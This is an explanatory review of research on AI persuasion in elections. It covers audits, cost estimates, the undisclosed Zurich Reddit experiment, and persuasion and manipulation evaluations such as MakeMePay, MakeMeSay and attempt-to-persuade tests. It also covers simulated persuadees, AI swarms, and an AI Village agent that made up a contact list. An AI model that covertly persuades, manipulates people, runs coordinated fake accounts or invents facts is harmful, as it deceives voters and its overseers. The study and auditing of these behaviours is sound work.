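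Participants in the same audit also asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. A slant of this kind would hardly change an election result by converting people, since it would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. But it could make both groups more certain of what they already think, which a net count of votes does not capture.

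Language models sometimes give explicit voting advice when users press for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude about strategic voting. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. The voter had set the goal herself, so the answer was closer to tactical help than to persuasion, but it could still have decided her vote.

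Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, which voters know little about, than on prominent races. A chatbot probably has the most influence in these lesser-known contests, because voters start with weaker opinions and see fewer competing messages. Users also seldom challenge what the chatbot tells them. In the Rutgers data, they asked for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent, although some may have checked elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

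### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign without a popular assistant of its own has to pay for people's attention. The framework that Chen and colleagues first circulated in 2025, since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, therefore combines reach and persuasion into a price:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ lasting effect of one exposure**

The researchers used 5 points, the amount that remained after five weeks in their college tuition experiment, as the effect of both the chatbot and the video. They then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot and compared the cost of each with that of an unskippable YouTube advertisement.

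| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, from an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, from a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but the comparison depends on the third column. Survey participants have to watch a video attentively, unlike people waiting for a YouTube clip, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would carry over. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest, partly because earlier field research had often found minimal effects from real campaigning, but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

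With the median answer, the advertisement's effect becomes 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter falls to about $7, far below the chatbot's $53. The chatbot could also do worse outside a survey. The researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific. If the conversation kept only half of its effect, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would double to about $106. The framework is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for deciding which method is better.

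Running the model cost only 5 cents of the $2.64, so cheaper AI would hardly change the cost per voter, but more persuasive AI would lower it. If the immediate effect were 20.3 points, as Chen and colleagues measured for newer models, instead of about 13, and the same proportion lasted, the $53 cost per voter would fall to about $34.

The low price of persuasion by chatbot matters less if chatbots can reach only a small number of people. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, and having a chatbot talk to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and, even under the pessimistic 1 percent assumption, yield 21,000 votes for about $2.1 million. For this reason, the researchers concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but that this could change as more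 people use them.

The calculation is very different for a company that already runs a popular assistant, or for someone who gains control of its instructions. The assistant already has users, and adding a sentence to a reply costs almost nothing.

### A worked estimate for a close election

Consider an imaginary election with 1,000,000 voters. Suppose, for illustration, that a persuader reaches 1 percent of them, or 10,000 people, and shifts that group's vote by 10 percentage points. The persuader gains 1,000 votes, or 500 if half the effect fades before election day.

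In a two-candidate contest, a vote that switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes. The table varies reach and keeps the other inputs the same, including the assumption that half the effect fades.

| Share of voters reached | Votes gained | Change in the gap between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 votes (0.01 points) |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 votes (0.1 points) |
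| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 votes (1 point) |
| 50% | 25,000 | 50,000 votes (5 points) |

With 1 percent reach, the persuader can change the outcome only if the election is practically tied. For example, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million, and with these inputs, a reach of about 0.1 percent could have closed that gap. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about five million, and closing that gap would have required a reach of about 2.4 percent.

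An effect of 10 points is a generous assumption for a presidential race. Lin and colleagues found roughly 2 points for Harris and Trump, which raises the required reach in Georgia to about 12 percent. That is more than the share of adults who told Pew they use chatbots for election information, and all the conversations would have to favour the same candidate. No one knows far in advance which state will be close, so a persuader would also have to pay for many conversations that make no difference.

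The covert assistant's results can be used in the same estimate, but multiplying them by the share of users who met an argument would be a mistake, because an intention-to-treat effect already includes the users who never did. If a tenth of the million voters used an assistant with an effect of 1 percentage point, it would gain 1,000 votes, as many as the conversation with a lasting 10-point effect that reached 1 percent of voters. This figure is very uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 1,600 votes lost to 3,700 gained and the experiment concerned an obscure policy.

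### Rival persuaders

These estimates apply when only one side is persuading. The effects of equally persuasive chatbots with equal reach would cancel out, so the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides. If one side reaches 3 percent of voters and the other reaches 1 percent, the first side's net gain is roughly what it would get from reaching 2 percent unopposed. A new model that both sides can rent may make campaigning more expensive without helping either.

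Whoever controls a popular assistant has access to its users that rivals cannot buy. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect an attempt to persuade those users by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for more political answers. But auditors who use new accounts could easily miss it, because the persuasion may depend on what each user already believes. In their own experiment, the hidden instruction made the assistant argue for basic income with some people and against it with others, based on their existing opinions. The Princeton approach, in which real users ask from their own accounts, is more likely to reveal this kind of targeting.

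### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where comments compete to change someone's mind. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments alongside those of human users. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

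In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The design cannot support a firm comparison with people, because human commenters choose which posts to answer instead of being assigned them at random, and may write only a line. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind. The forum's members have asked to hear opposing arguments, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the comments would persuade people who have not. Still, the comments persuaded some posters who had other replies to read and were not paid to read them, which survey experiments cannot show.

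The experiment became notorious for how the researchers ran it. They did not ask the forum's users for consent, and they posted AI comments without disclosing them, which the forum's rules prohibited. Some of the AI accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In some instructions, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards, and they made it public in April 2025.

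A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists cannot examine a final, reviewed version of the results.

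Velez and colleagues avoided these problems by recruiting volunteers and telling them at the outset that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about or which side it would take. The warning may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users and so reduced the measured effect.

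## Tests that replace human participants with software

Experiments on people can take months and require thousands of paid participants, while developers release new models every few months and may want to compare many versions before each release. Some experiments would also be unethical, such as trying to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group. Replacing the participants with software avoids both problems. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test that covers 600 topics and takes about 10 minutes for a model that runs on its developer's servers.

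| Test | What goes in | Score | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated persuadee | A claim, a starting opinion and a model that plays a person | Change in the opinion that the simulated person reports | Which models or instructions move the simulator most |
| Model judge | Written arguments | The judge's choice or rating | Which text another model considers stronger |
| Persuasion game | Two models with conflicting goals | Payments or secret words obtained | Whether one model can manipulate another under fixed rules |
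| Forum comparison | Real posts, with replies by people and by a model | Readers' ratings | How the model's writing compares with that of forum users |
| Willingness test | Requests to persuade or deceive | Attempts and refusals | How well the model's safeguards work |

### Simulated persuadees and model judges

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person another model tries to persuade. The evaluator gives the persuadee a claim and a starting opinion, such as 30 out of 100 for "Social media are making people stupid." The two models then talk for a few turns, and the score is the difference between the persuadee's first and last ratings.

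Replacing participants with software makes large comparisons easier to run. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, analysed 255 conversations with people and ran 7,290 with software, 405 for each combination of six persuaders and three simulated persuadees. Every persuader in the simulations also faced the same starting opinions, which researchers can't arrange exactly with people.

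A model judge reads two arguments and picks the stronger one, or rates each separately, without any conversation. Judges are better at detecting whether a text is persuasive than at measuring how persuasive it is. Kowal and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write messages at different levels of persuasive intensity and had a judge identify the level. The judge was right 86 percent of the time on the coarsest scale, but only 2 percent of the time on a scale with 100 levels. The second figure is a harsh measure because an answer of 84 counts as wrong when the instruction was 85, but the judge also chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often.

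### Persuasion games

OpenAI used two games to test its models in 2024 and 2025. In one, MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. The con artist has to talk GPT-4o into handing over money. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per model and measured how often the con artist got a payment and how much of the available $100,000 it collected.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the released version of o1 got a payment in 27 percent of conversations but collected only 4 percent of the money, averaging roughly $15 per payment. A version without safety training got paid slightly less often, in 24 percent of conversations, but collected 5 percent of the money. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025), GPT-4.5 had the highest payment rate, at 57 percent of conversations. But it often asked for only two or three dollars, and OpenAI's deep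 research model collected more money overall, 21 percent of the total, so the models' ranking depended on whether they were scored by payment rate or by money collected.

In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", without saying it first. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, and the model loses if GPT-4o can then guess the word. GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of the time and deep research 24 percent. The game tests whether a model can steer a conversation unnoticed, which is relevant to deception, but it doesn't require the model to change anyone's opinion.

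OpenAI described these scores as probable lower bounds because better instructions or tools might make the models more successful. But the scores measure success against GPT-4o, and people may be harder to fool. In the GPT-4.5 system card, the company said it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure.

### Comparison with forum replies

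For another test, OpenAI collected existing posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum from the Zurich experiment, along with persuasive replies by forum users. Its models wrote replies to the same posts, but OpenAI posted nothing to the forum, so there was no live debate. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

The result is a percentile, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen reply by the model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen reply by a person. GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored between about 80 and 90 percent. OpenAI would have considered a score above 95 percent clearly superhuman.

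A percentile doesn't show how much more persuasive the model is than people. If every human reply scored 3, the model would be at 100 percent whether all its replies scored 4 or 5. The evaluators were judging arguments about somebody else's opinion, so their ratings don't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The posts were already public, so the models' training data may have included some of the successful replies.

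OpenAI also showed people two short political messages written by different models and asked which was more persuasive. The version of o1 without safety training won 47.1 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the newer model had no advantage in this kind of writing.

### Testing willingness

Measuring a model's willingness to persuade is easier to automate than measuring its persuasiveness, because the evaluator only has to recognise what the model is trying to do. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval by Kowal and colleagues, a model is instructed to argue for one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless matters of taste to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. GPT-4o plays a person who disagrees, with a starting opinion of 20 or less out of 100. A second copy of GPT-4o labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and another model identifies refusals.

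Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade in 59 of 100 cases where the statement promoted a serious crime such as mass murder or torture, but it refused every time the researchers asked directly for help with the same acts. Its safeguards evidently worked better against requests for help than against requests to persuade.

The labels agreed with the majority view of three human researchers on 84 percent of a sample of messages, and on 77 percent of those about serious crimes. When other models played the persuadee or did the labelling, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the crime statements ranged from 56 to 74 percent. The test can therefore distinguish a model that usually complies from one that almost never does, but a difference of a few points between models means little.

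Settings can matter more than the choice of labeller. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10 percent of the crime statements, while Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered Gemini's rate to 75 percent. Gemini's rate was about 90 percent when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25 percent when it did a lot. The other two models stayed near zero at either setting.

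Developers run similar tests of how models handle requests to interfere in elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Because half the requests are legitimate, a model that refused everything would score only 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent of them. In simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, Opus 4.7 scored 94 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 percent.

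In its October 2026 post on the midterms, Anthropic reported that about 0.002 percent of conversations, or about five in a sample of 250,000, contained requests that broke its election rules. The count covers only Anthropic's consumer app and would miss an operation that disguised its purpose well or used another company's model.

### Why refusal is not inability

A model that refuses to write propaganda may still be very good at writing it. The clearest evidence comes from testing the same model with and without its safeguards. When Kowal and colleagues further trained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, the rates at which it attempted persuasion on five kinds of serious crime rose from 48–91 percent to 93–100 percent. The training changed what the model was willing to do, but the test cannot show whether it also changed how persuasive the model was.

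Anthropic found a larger contrast when it tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task, so those results don't show what the models could do. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 without safeguards remained well below the ability needed for an autonomous operation, while the fully trained version refused. Anthropic had updated the test since the earlier results, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 was less able than Opus 4.7.

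Mixing the two measures can also make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI left the released version of o1 out of its comparison of political messages because the model refused to write them. If OpenAI had counted each refusal as a loss, o1 would have looked very unpersuasive. For a model that anyone can download, the result without safeguards matters more, because users can remove the safeguards.

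A model's willingness to manipulate people doesn't establish that it can, either. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but that the study was too small to tell whether the increase was real.

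### How well software predicts people

The reference standard for all these tests is an experiment in which real people report their opinions, and model judges compare poorly with it. Chen, Chen and Li (*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, 2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed mind. Eight models played the original poster, read the replies one at a time, and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

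The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, while tossing a coin would have been wrong 50 percent of the time. The researchers express this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, it has a simple form here:

**kappa = 1 − 2 × error rate**

GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, had an error rate of 41.1 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.18. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.08. Someone reading the same replies might also have done badly, because a delta depends on one person's patience and mood. Judges that see both replies together may do better.

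Some models accepted too many replies as persuasive and others too few. The correct share was 50 percent, but based on the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent and GLM-4.7 only about 33 percent. Taking a vote among several models would not solve the problem, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the post, while people were more often persuaded by something new.

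Predictions improve somewhat when the software can read a whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated their beliefs before and after. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Four models then predicted the final ratings from the transcripts and the initial ratings. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

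The models' predictions were of little use for individuals. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of about 22 points. The models' error was 20 to 22 points.

Averages were much closer, with errors between 1.6 points too low and 2.8 points too high. Over 1,000 conversations, random errors of 20 points shrink to an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the average, but a systematic error doesn't shrink. An error of 2.8 points is about as large as conversation's advantage over a written message in the British experiments. It would cancel out in a comparison of two chatbots if it were the same for both, but it may differ. One of the four models, Llama 3.1, overestimated belief change more when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

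Simulated persuadees have a harder task because they must invent their replies, whereas these transcripts included what the real people had said. Some researchers hope to make simulators more realistic by giving them personal profiles, and *Ψ-Bench* (2026) proposes a test that uses such profiles. But in Shen and colleagues' study, information about participants' demographics and personalities did not consistently improve the predictions.

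Automated searches for manipulation did even worse. Of nine measures taken from earlier research, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulators of human participants change their stated opinions even when given no reasons to. They compared GPT-5 with a script that only repeated that the claim was true or false. On a 100-point scale, the script moved the simplest simulator 7.6 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, about internet censorship, the script moved it by 89 points and GPT-5 by less than 1.

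The researchers built an alternative that stores its beliefs as probabilities, one for the claim under debate and others for a few related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments, and a fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities according to each argument's direction, relevance and strength. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. The simulator's beliefs shifted less in response to the script than to GPT-5.

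The choice of simulator changed the ranking of persuaders. Compared with five leading models, the script ranked first with one ordinary simulator and second with the other, but last with the alternative simulator. The researchers tested only GPT-5 on people, so there is no human ranking to check these against, but a simulator that ranks bare repetition above leading models is hard to trust.

The evidence that the alternative simulator behaves like a person is mixed. On a scale of human-likeness, it scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and the simplest simulator 64.7. But GPT-5.4 assigned the scores, so the check relies on another model judge. All three simulators had almost the same error when the researchers compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions.

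A simulator should be tested on how it reacts to persuasion, because it could reproduce the public's average opinion on a tax perfectly and still respond to arguments differently than people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists earlier checks that range from comparisons of average answers to a simulation of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Only checks against experiments address this problem. The judge that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on human conversations passed a practical version of the test, because the replies it chose were more persuasive to new participants. A judge can therefore be useful if it learns from how people responded.

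### When the ranking is right but the sizes are wrong

Suppose a developer tests three imaginary models on people and on a simulated persuadee, with these average shifts on a 100-point scale:

| Model | Shift among people | Shift in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points | 12 points |
| B | 6 points | 15 points |
| C | 8 points | 30 points |

The simulator ranks the models correctly, so if the developer could run only one human experiment, they could use the simulator to correctly choose C as the model to study. If it also ranks instructions and model versions correctly, it could help the developer choose the most persuasive instructions for that experiment or flag a new version that seems more persuasive than the last.

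The simulator could not support a decision that depends on the size of the effect. If the developer's policy required extra safeguards at 10 points, all three models would need them according to the simulator, but none would according to the human results. A simulator that underestimated the effect would be more dangerous, because it could clear a model that needed safeguards. The simulator also makes C look twice as persuasive as B, when C's real effect is only a third larger, and any estimate of votes gained based on the simulator's results would be far too high.

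Rescaling the results would help only partly. After testing A on people, the developer might divide every simulated result by four. This would give an estimate of 7.5 points for C, close to the true 8, but only 3.75 for B, whose true value is 6.

Ranking three models correctly is weak evidence that the simulator can rank others, since random guessing would get the order right one time in six. With six models, the chance falls to one in 720. The developer would also need to repeat the check whenever a new model argued differently, because a simulator tested only on careful reasoning may still change its answers when a claim is merely repeated.

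## Measuring coordination and collective action

The experiments on petitions and donations cannot show how a chatbot would affect collective action such as a strike, where each person's choice depends on how many others join. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Thresholds vary with what people stand to gain or lose, so teachers without tenure would probably wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would.

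### Why individual effects do not add up

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins.

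A formula gives the outcome for any crowd:

**r(t + 1) = F(r(t))**

Here r(t) is the share of people taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 percent are taking part at one step, the share taking part at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60 percent or less. Participation settles when F(r(t)) equals r(t).

Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Applied to 100 such people, the formula gives about 4 rioters when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all of them riot when it is 13, because the wider spread puts a few more people at the low end, where the chain starts.

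Average effects can therefore badly mislead an evaluator. Suppose two chatbots separately talk to the crowd that produced one rioter. The first lowers the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people by 10 each, so the average threshold falls by 5, but there is still one rioter. The second lowers a single person's threshold from 2 to 1, so the average falls by 0.01, but all 100 people riot. A standard persuasion experiment would rate the first chatbot as far more effective.

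Reasoning backwards from the outcome is just as risky, as Granovetter warned. A large protest after a chatbot campaign, or the lack of one, is weak evidence about whether the chatbot was persuasive.

### Changing what people believe about others

People decide whether to join based on how many participants they believe there are, which may differ from the real number. In the crowd that stalled, one convincing fake rioter would be enough to get the rest to join. The two people with threshold 2 would see what looked like two rioters and join, and the others would follow, even though nobody's view of the riot or willingness to take risks for it had changed.

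A language model could therefore affect collective action by changing what people think others believe or will do. It could encourage action by exaggerating support for a cause, or discourage it by making a popular cause look unpopular. An opinion scale would not detect either effect. Such deception has limits, though, because people who come to a march expecting thousands can see when there are only 20, and invented participants do not make the march any safer.

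The closest experimental evidence concerns small groups of chatbots that openly agree with one another. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 British and American participants joined group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant's opinion. In another, one opposed it and two supported it. In the last, the two supporters switched sides one after the other. On factual questions, participants' opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed them from the start. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

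Those results don't isolate the effect of a majority, because three opponents also supply more counterarguments than one. The main comparison used the absolute size of each change, so it counted participants who moved away from the agents as well as those who moved towards them. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly.

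*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how groups reach agreement without debate. People and AI agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, each time paired with a random, anonymous partner whose description they then saw. The researchers varied the share of AI agents in the group and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

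| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

A few agents helped people agree, a larger number made agreement harder, and a large majority restored agreement, but on the agents' wording. Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with 75 percent agents settled on "triangle" and "square". The agents had no instruction to get their wording adopted, but they began with similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than people did. When the researchers told agents to keep their own descriptions, agreement fell by a further 9.6 percent, but the agents had more influence over what the groups agreed on.

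Describing a shape carries no risk and involves no loyalties, so these shares are weak evidence about politics. The 12.5 percent condition also had only three agents. Still, the results do not support the idea that a few AI participants can easily take over a group's conventions.

No published experiment appears to have tested both whether AI accounts change how much support people think a cause has and whether those people then act on that belief.

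### Many accounts acting as one

Researchers worry most about the ability of language models to run many accounts that pose as independent people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article later published in *Science*, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

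People ran earlier influence operations by hand, which limited how much they could post and how quickly they could adjust. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could remove those limits and tailor messages to many communities at once. People often take their opinions from their peers, so if seemingly unconnected members of different communities expressed the same view, it would look like a broad consensus. Many voices are good evidence only if they are independent, so readers would give the view too much weight, and some would pass it on. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms reward engagement and moderate content.

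Simulations support the first half of this argument, that agents can coordinate with little direction. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network with 10 campaign agents, which promoted a candidate and a hashtag, and 40 agents that played ordinary users. In the simplest version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they held regular strategy discussions.

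| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that boosted a teammate | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Reposts by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the audience (0 to 1) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

The agents boosted one another about as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they had planned together. Coordination increased reposts but did not bring more comments or a more varied audience. Campaign accounts made up a fifth of this network, far more than an operation could expect on a large platform. The researchers ran each version only three times.

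In a larger simulation, a competition at the University of New South Wales, student teams spent four weeks building bots to sway simulated voters in an election on an in-house social network. The bots wrote more than 7 million posts, over 60 percent of all content, according to Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative*, and one candidate won narrowly. When the organisers reran the election without bots, the other candidate won, with a swing of 1.78 percent. UNSW's *Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (2025) calls this a margin that could decide a real election. A single rerun is weak evidence if the simulated voters behave at all randomly, and real voters rarely use a network where bots write most of the posts.

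Both simulations depend on software reacting to social pressure as people do, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) surveyed 391 people before and after they read comments on topics such as basic income and penalty shoot-outs. Models given each person's profile and the same comments struggled to reproduce the changes in opinion. Moore and colleagues also found that repetition alone can sway simulated people, and swarms are especially good at repetition. Simulations may therefore exaggerate a swarm's effect.

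Anthropic's tests of whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself have the same weakness. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model working on a mock social media platform with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. Each scenario has 70 success criteria. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview met 59.5 percent of them in the first scenario and 42.1 percent in the second. It was still poor at managing a network of false identities and coordinating their posts, the skills that define a swarm.

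By September 2026 this test was no longer informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models, and because its targets were simulated. Weeks earlier, the company had placed Claude Opus 5 well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. If both models took the same version of the test, either the ability to run a campaign improved very quickly or the scores measure it poorly.

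### Reach and detection

The main reason to doubt that swarms will be as powerful as Schroeder and colleagues fear is that writing posts was never the hardest part of an influence operation. They themselves cite the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, but more labour would not necessarily have brought the additional posts more readers.

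An extreme example comes from the AI Village, a public project in which AI agents with their own computers pursue goals together. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a blogging site for AI agents on which one Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. In the same period, the village's GPT-5.4 agent gained barely 10 followers on Twitter. Neither agent was trying to pass as a crowd of people, so a deceptive operation might do better, but it would also have to compete for scarce attention.

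People sometimes choose to listen to AI accounts. In an experiment with small social networks, *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that 70.2 percent of participants who were offered a bot to follow did so at least once, and about 38 percent did so in all three rounds. However, the bot was one of only a few accounts they could choose from, whereas on a real platform it would first have to get noticed among millions.

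Platforms also look for coordination, usually by searching for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The simulated campaign agents would have been easy to find this way. Their posts averaged about 0.9 in similarity, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users, and the agents were two to three times as likely as ordinary users to repost the same content. Schroeder and colleagues expect better agents to vary their style and timing. But accounts that never repeat or boost one another create less of an impression of agreement, so an operation has to give up some influence to stay hidden.

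Detectors can mistake genuine movements for fake campaigns, because real supporters also post similar messages in bursts. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 sudden campaigns, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fake ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones. It would flag 90 fake campaigns and 495 real ones, so removing everything flagged would take down more than five real campaigns for each fake one.

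### Helping real people agree

A model could also help an existing or potential group act together without deceiving anyone. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, 99 people are willing to join if enough others do, and if all 100 acted at once, everyone's condition would be met. They fail to act only because nobody knows the others' conditions. An assistant that privately collected those conditions could tell everyone that acting together would satisfy them all, which would have the same effect as the fake rioter.

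Before acting together, a group has to agree on what it wants. The best-known experiment on this tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), participants write down their opinions, one model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly people would endorse each draft. The participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it. More than 56 percent preferred its statements to those of human mediators, a modest advantage over the 50 percent that would mean no preference.

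Critics object to making agreement the goal. The same article cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that a consensus-seeking system may conflict with the free exchange the philosopher Jürgen Habermas had in mind. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a statement could also set out where a group disagrees, which would help the group prepare for a vote or a negotiation.

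These studies measure which statements people prefer and endorse, but not whether the group later acts together. People can endorse a statement that commits them to nothing. *Habermolt* (2026) also points out that AI mediation saves more time for the mediator than for participants, who still have to read, write and return. Its remedy is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves participants effort, but it is unclear whether anyone would feel bound by the outcome.

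### Helping real people turn up

A few field trials have recorded real gatherings, though none had a control group. The AI Village's agents set themselves the goal of gathering 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The agents wrote the invitations, ran the sign-up form and found a host, but after 20 days humans told them to give up on finding a venue, and humans also supplied a livestreamer. The agents also spent four days looking for a 93-person contact list that one of them had made up.

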